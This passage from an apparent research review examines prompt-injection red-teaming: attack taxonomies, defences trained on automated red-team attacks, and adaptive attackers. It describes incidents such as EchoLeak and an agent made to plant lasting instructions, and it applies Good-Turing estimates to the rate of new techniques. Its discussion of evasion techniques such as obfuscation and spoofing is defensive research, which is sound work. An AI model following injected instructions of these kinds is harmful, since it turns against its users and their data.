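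Maple and colleagues compare the union of 36 variants with one run of the best variant, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Running the best variant 36 times would be a fairer baseline. Errors by the automated judge are probably a smaller problem, since it scored no successes in 2,400 answers from each of Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B to the most heavily coded requests.

Union coverage counts requests, so it doesn't show how many techniques work. Damianakis and Psounis found this when they combined the results of two searches for prompt injections. The search that kept refining a strong ready-made attack broke 68.2% of scenarios in its full run, using 20 of the 34 catalogued techniques. Adding the search that worked through the catalogue raised the share of broken scenarios only to 70.6%, but it raised the number of successful techniques to 32.

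The second search added almost nothing by the first count, but by the second count it found 12 more ways to break the model. This matters to a developer who plans to block the known attacks, because a scenario remains vulnerable if even one other technique works on it.

### Narrow attack sets and the defences trained on them

Developers often train a model on the successful attacks that a red team collects. If most of the attacks use the same few techniques, the model may learn to resist those techniques and little else.

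In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues report an apparent example. They trained the small model Qwen3 4B on ready-made injections and on attacks from RL-Hammer, a program that learns by trial and error which injections succeed. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the model better resisted the kinds of attack it had seen, but the success rate of one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

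The 25.7% is the rate before any of this training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of clustered attacks from the effect of training in general. The rise is 21 of 420 test cases, which could be partly chance. Across all the unseen ready-made attacks, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The training therefore gave some general protection but left at least one family of attacks as effective as before.

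Five months later, the same team ran a broader comparison in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training models on attacks from three automated red teams. Two of these, RL-Hammer and PISmith, are designed mainly to produce successful attacks. Their training also favors varied text, but a program can achieve this by changing the wording while keeping the same strategy.

PIPETTE's own red team earns an extra reward for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as email addresses, and software condenses the descriptions into a list of reusable strategies. Another model then scores how fully the list explains each new attack, from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

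success × (1 − explanation score),

where success is 1 or 0. A reworded version of a familiar attack earns almost nothing, and neither does a novel attack that fails.

He and colleagues trained two models on each collection of attacks, using two methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes, and imitation of safe behaviour. They tested each trained model with three unseen attacks on 40 tasks. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best.

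| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith was the more successful of the first two attackers, breaking 68.8% of the training tasks on Qwen3 4B, compared with 33.4% for RL-Hammer. Yet in three of the four rows, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to break than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so only the 20-point gap in the first row is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks.

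PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defender in every row. This fits the idea that variety helps, but PIPETTE also broke the most training tasks and collected the most attacks: 8,299 on Qwen3 4B, compared with 7,132 for PISmith and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. A fairer test would train each defender on the same number of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a jailbreak study, *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, that held training set size fixed and found that covering more attack skills improved resistance to unseen attacks. They have not yet trained a defender on their own collection, so it is unknown whether covering more of their 34 techniques would have the same benefit.

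## Attacks outside the catalogue: adaptive attackers and new techniques

A red team can test everything in its catalogue and still miss an attack. The attack may combine more techniques than any single test did, build up its effect over a conversation or several documents, change in response to the target's answers, or use a technique that nobody has listed. Extra tests can cover larger combinations, and extra factors can cover some of what happens in a conversation. But a red team can't write down an adaptive attack in advance or list a technique it doesn't know about.

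### Combinations larger than the tests

LLMail-Inject, a public competition, gives some idea of how many parts attackers combine. Participants tried to trick a simulated email assistant protected by several defences. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 attack templates from the competition with the six classes of PIAtlas, their taxonomy of how injections are worded. About 77% of the templates combined three or more classes, compared with less than a quarter of the templates from published benchmarks. Nearly every template contains instruction manipulation, so most of the competition's templates combined it with at least two other classes.

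This shows that people under pressure use combinations that a test of pairs may miss. It isn't evidence that larger combinations work better, since only 1.4% of the competition's distinct submissions achieved their goal.

This gap is the easiest to close because the parts are already in the catalogue. The six classes form only 20 triples. The 34 techniques form 5,984, but an automated red team could still test them all, especially if one attack can contain several triples.

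### Conversations and documents

Suppose an attacker asks the detective-novel model which characters have no alibi, then which of those had a motive, then which of those could have reached the library. The attacker never asks for the ending, but the answers together may reveal it. Damianakis and Psounis treat the sequence of messages as delivery, which PIAtlas leaves out, and label each message separately. When each request goes slightly further than the last, they classify the conversation as "commitment", a persuasion technique, spread over several turns. That is reasonable, but a red team could mark commitment as covered after testing it in a single message and never test the gradual version.

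An attack's effects can also outlast the session. In February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer disclosed that a web page could get the AI agent OpenClaw to run a script that planted lasting instructions. A test that ended when the agent finished with the page would have missed whatever those instructions did later.

Some of this fits into a covering array. A red team can vary the number of messages, the order of fixed messages, whether the attack arrives in one piece, and whether the agent keeps its memory between sessions. But it can't write a message in advance if that message depends on the model's last reply. For example, if the model names two characters without alibis, the attacker asks about those two, so the next message may be different in every run.

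### Attackers who adapt

Dynamic attacks respond to the target's answers and can succeed where static ones have stopped making progress. Timm and colleagues left them for later versions of their standard, partly because dynamic attacks are often more complex and expensive.

Defences that look strong against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had seemed to cut attack success rates to nearly zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. In another study, attackers with access to the models' internals beat each of eight agent defences more than half the time.

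Adaptive attackers may also choose different techniques. The table compares the 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject with 4,663 from published benchmarks.

| Class | Published benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

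The competitors could revise their attacks after seeing how the defences responded, and they relied far more on disguising text (obfuscation) and faking its source than the benchmark attacks did. Labelling errors explain little of the difference. After Damianakis and Psounis corrected the figures using a hand-labelled sample, the obfuscation rate was still 63% in the competition and 5% in the benchmarks. Leaving out the benchmark ASB, whose 2,000 templates contain almost no obfuscation, raises the benchmark rate only to about 9%.

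The cause of the difference is harder to identify. No comparison group attacked an undefended assistant, so the email setting or the competition's rules may explain part of it. The figures combine all the scenarios and levels of defence, so they can't show which defence led people to use obfuscation. They also come from the first phase of one competition, and the sample over-represents attacks that got the assistant to use its email tool. Many templates are near-copies, so a few persistent people may have strongly influenced the percentages. Since nearly all submissions failed, the table shows what people tried rather than what worked.

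A red team can't list the text of an adaptive attack as a level, but it can treat the attacker's method and number of attempts as factors. For example, it could give an adaptive attacker 100 attempts with each class of technique and report the results for each class separately. This would prevent the attacker from spending every attempt on one technique, but two runs of the same test could still produce completely different prompts.

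A good adaptive attacker's failure can be strong evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this evidence by comparing how often the same procedure would break an unsafe model and a safe one. Suppose an attacker would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model. Now suppose each prompt in a fixed benchmark has a 0.1% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance of breaking a safe one. About 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to provide as much evidence. But if the adaptive attacker would also break 85% of safe models, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model.

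These rates are invented for illustration, and a red team would rarely know the actual rates for a real attacker and a new model. Kaur thinks the most important open question for this analysis is how well adaptive attacks can reveal rare harms.

### How often new techniques appear

Iyer and colleagues write that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy. They counted 1,173 claims of a new attack among 6,366 mentions of attacks in research papers, or 18.4%. The language model that extracted the mentions marked an attack as new if the paper presented it as its own contribution, whether or not it worked differently from earlier attacks.

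The 18% therefore measures how often researchers claim novelty, not how often an attack falls outside the taxonomy. The team placed every group of attacks it judged to be in scope in its tree, and it added only two of the 507 leaves after this sorting.

The rate also depends on whether one counts mentions or groups of attacks. Famous attacks appear in hundreds of papers, which lowers the share of mentions that are new. Of the 2,521 groups, 1,133 (45%) are new.

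The 18% figure could be too high or too low, so Iyer and colleagues call it an "apparent rate". They reviewed 76 doubtful entries and corrected 33 false claims, including 15 generic labels and five rediscoveries that didn't credit the original, but this check would miss a false claim if no other paper contradicted it. The language model may also have missed some new attacks, since it missed nine lesser-known attacks out of 85 in a check of 13 papers. The rate fell from 26.9% in the second half of 2023 to 14.7% a year later, but had risen to 20.4% by the first half of 2026, so researchers don't seem to be running out of attacks they consider new.

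Automated search can also add to a catalogue. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* describes a program that built prompts from phrases, blocks of text fragments, separators and instructions, and tested them on the open model Llama 3 8B Instruct. When a block repeatedly scored well, the program named it and added it to its list of parts. It added 40 blocks from a curated pool of 5,000 fragments, but none from a random pool of the same size, so it discovered useful parts only when given promising material. Most of the new parts were pieces of code and markup, which would probably fall under PIAtlas's obfuscation category, since that category already includes meaningless strings.

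### Whether new attacks need new categories

This is the usual reply to worries about unlisted techniques: most new attacks recombine known mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis found no earlier category that needed a seventh class, and none of their thirteen public incidents used more than three. All thirteen used instruction manipulation, and four used nothing else. Five used structural spoofing, two each used social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion, and one used obfuscation. (Documented variants of two attacks add one more case of spoofing and one of obfuscation.)

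However, Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that much of the ingenuity in the thirteen incidents went into delivery rather than wording. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, an email addressed its instructions to the human reader so that a filter wouldn't recognise them as an attack on an AI. It also gave a compliance reason for not mentioning the email. PIAtlas labels these techniques as instruction manipulation and social engineering. But the attack also relied on Copilot retrieving the email automatically, and on a way to send data out that its safeguards missed. Damianakis and Psounis count both as delivery. A red team could have tested both classes of wording without finding this route.

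Changing the route can also expose a weakness that developers thought they had fixed. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of one of its models, after being trained to recognise injections in tool output, were more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. The same instructions could have been used in both places.

The lack of a seventh class is also weaker evidence than it seems, because broad classes absorb new attacks easily. Damianakis and Psounis add a class only if it works through a new mechanism, can't be a technique within an existing class, appears in at least three independent sources or incidents, and calls for a different kind of defence. These rules are sensible for keeping a taxonomy stable, but they mean that an attack that has appeared only once can't justify a new class, however unusual it is. Damianakis and Psounis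 also drew on published attacks when they designed the six classes, so it is not surprising that published attacks fit.

A stronger test would freeze the list of 34 techniques on a set date, label every attack published afterwards, and count how many used a technique not on the list. Testers could also check whether models that resisted the known techniques in a class resisted the new ones. If they often didn't, knowing that a new attack belonged to a familiar class would give little assurance that those models could resist it.

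### Estimating the chance of a new technique

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they see is to belong to a new species. The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding is of a new type is

*f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of findings so far and *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

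Suppose volunteers attack the detective-novel model independently, and the developer collects 200 successful attacks, one per volunteer. The attacks use 30 techniques, eight of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is then 8 / 200 = 4%.

This works because the 200 attacks could have arrived in any order, so any of them could have come last. The last attack's technique would have been new only if no other attack used it, and eight of the 200 attacks meet that condition.

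The estimate can be quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / *n*).

At 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 36 percentage points for 200 findings and 5 points for 10,000. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of types.

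Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 reports, the estimated probability of encountering an undiscovered bug averaged 8.1%, close to the true average of 7.7%. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although they describe it as a conservative upper bound. It was below the true value in 43% of the simulated samples.

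They also stress that the developer must count every encounter with a bug. Many bug trackers have one entry per bug, however many users reported it, so every type appears exactly once and the estimate is 100%. A catalogue of unique jailbreak techniques has the same problem, so a red team needs its full log of successful attacks.

The estimate depends just as much on how the developer defines a type. If the developer sorts the 200 attacks into six broad classes, there may be no class with only one attack, which would make the estimate zero. If the developer counts every wording as its own type, the estimate could be close to 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to text generated by language models, notes that treating paraphrases as different types makes the estimate too high.

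Among the thirteen incidents, only one class, obfuscation, appears exactly once, but four incidents used a set of classes that no other incident used. If each set counts as a type, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident uses a new set is 4/13, or 31%. Thirteen incidents are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the attacks that researchers disclose aren't a random sample. Still, the figure suggests that even if six classes are enough, many of their combinations have yet to appear.

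### From software testing to AI

Software testers already use this estimate in fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find bugs. In *STADS* (2018), a "species" can be a path that an input takes through the software. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if the fuzzer hasn't found any bugs, the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new species is also an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a bug.

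The estimate depends on who or what does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's estimate applies to inputs from that fuzzer, not to inputs from ordinary users. Similarly, an estimate from one automated red team describes what that program is likely to find next, but a person with different habits may find something new on the first try.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for developers who need to decide when to stop testing. Ordinary confidence limits assume the number of tests was fixed in advance. A developer who checks the limit after every test and stops as soon as it looks good may have stopped at a lucky moment. Li and colleagues calculate a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

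One test of the method used about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. It needed only 896 carefully checked labels when a cheaper automated labeller handled the rest, but the number of sessions it needed rose to 8,943. The failures were mostly ordinary ones from normal use, so the numbers may be very different for jailbreaks.

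### Why adaptive attempts break the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that findings are independent and that the probability of each technique stays the same from one finding to the next. Adaptive attackers violate both assumptions. Suppose one volunteer finds that the Welsh translation works and sends 100 more versions of it. The developer now has 300 successes but still only eight techniques seen once, so the estimate falls from 4% to 2.7% even though the developer has learned almost nothing about other techniques.

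If the developer rewards volunteers only for new techniques, they will avoid familiar ones, and the estimate will instead overstate how often ordinary attackers would find something new. The probabilities also change when the developer fixes a weakness or when an attacker learns from a refusal. *STADS* raises the same problem with fuzzers that use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones.

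Counting each technique once per volunteer would remove much of the repetition, but volunteers who share ideas or read the same papers would still not be independent.

Li and colleagues can correct for changes in how tests are chosen if the tester knows the odds of choosing each test. If a red team tests Welsh requests five times as often as users send them, it counts each new failure in Welsh as a fifth of a failure. But nobody can calculate the odds that a person who has just read a refusal will think of a new disguise for the request. Li and colleagues also point out that no stopping rule would work if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily between attempts, because testers could learn nothing about the next attempt from past ones.

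Another approach is to estimate how many techniques remain undiscovered by comparing the findings of two teams. Software testers borrowed this method, known as capture-recapture, from ecology. Suppose one team finds 20 working techniques, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's techniques, so if the teams are independent, it has probably found about half of all techniques, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. But teams that use the same catalogue tend to find the same techniques and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate of what is missing too low.

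Even an accurate estimate of how often new techniques appear doesn't measure how much damage they can do. If one in 25 successful attacks uses a new technique, the developer may not see another new technique for weeks, but whoever discovers one can use it repeatedly.
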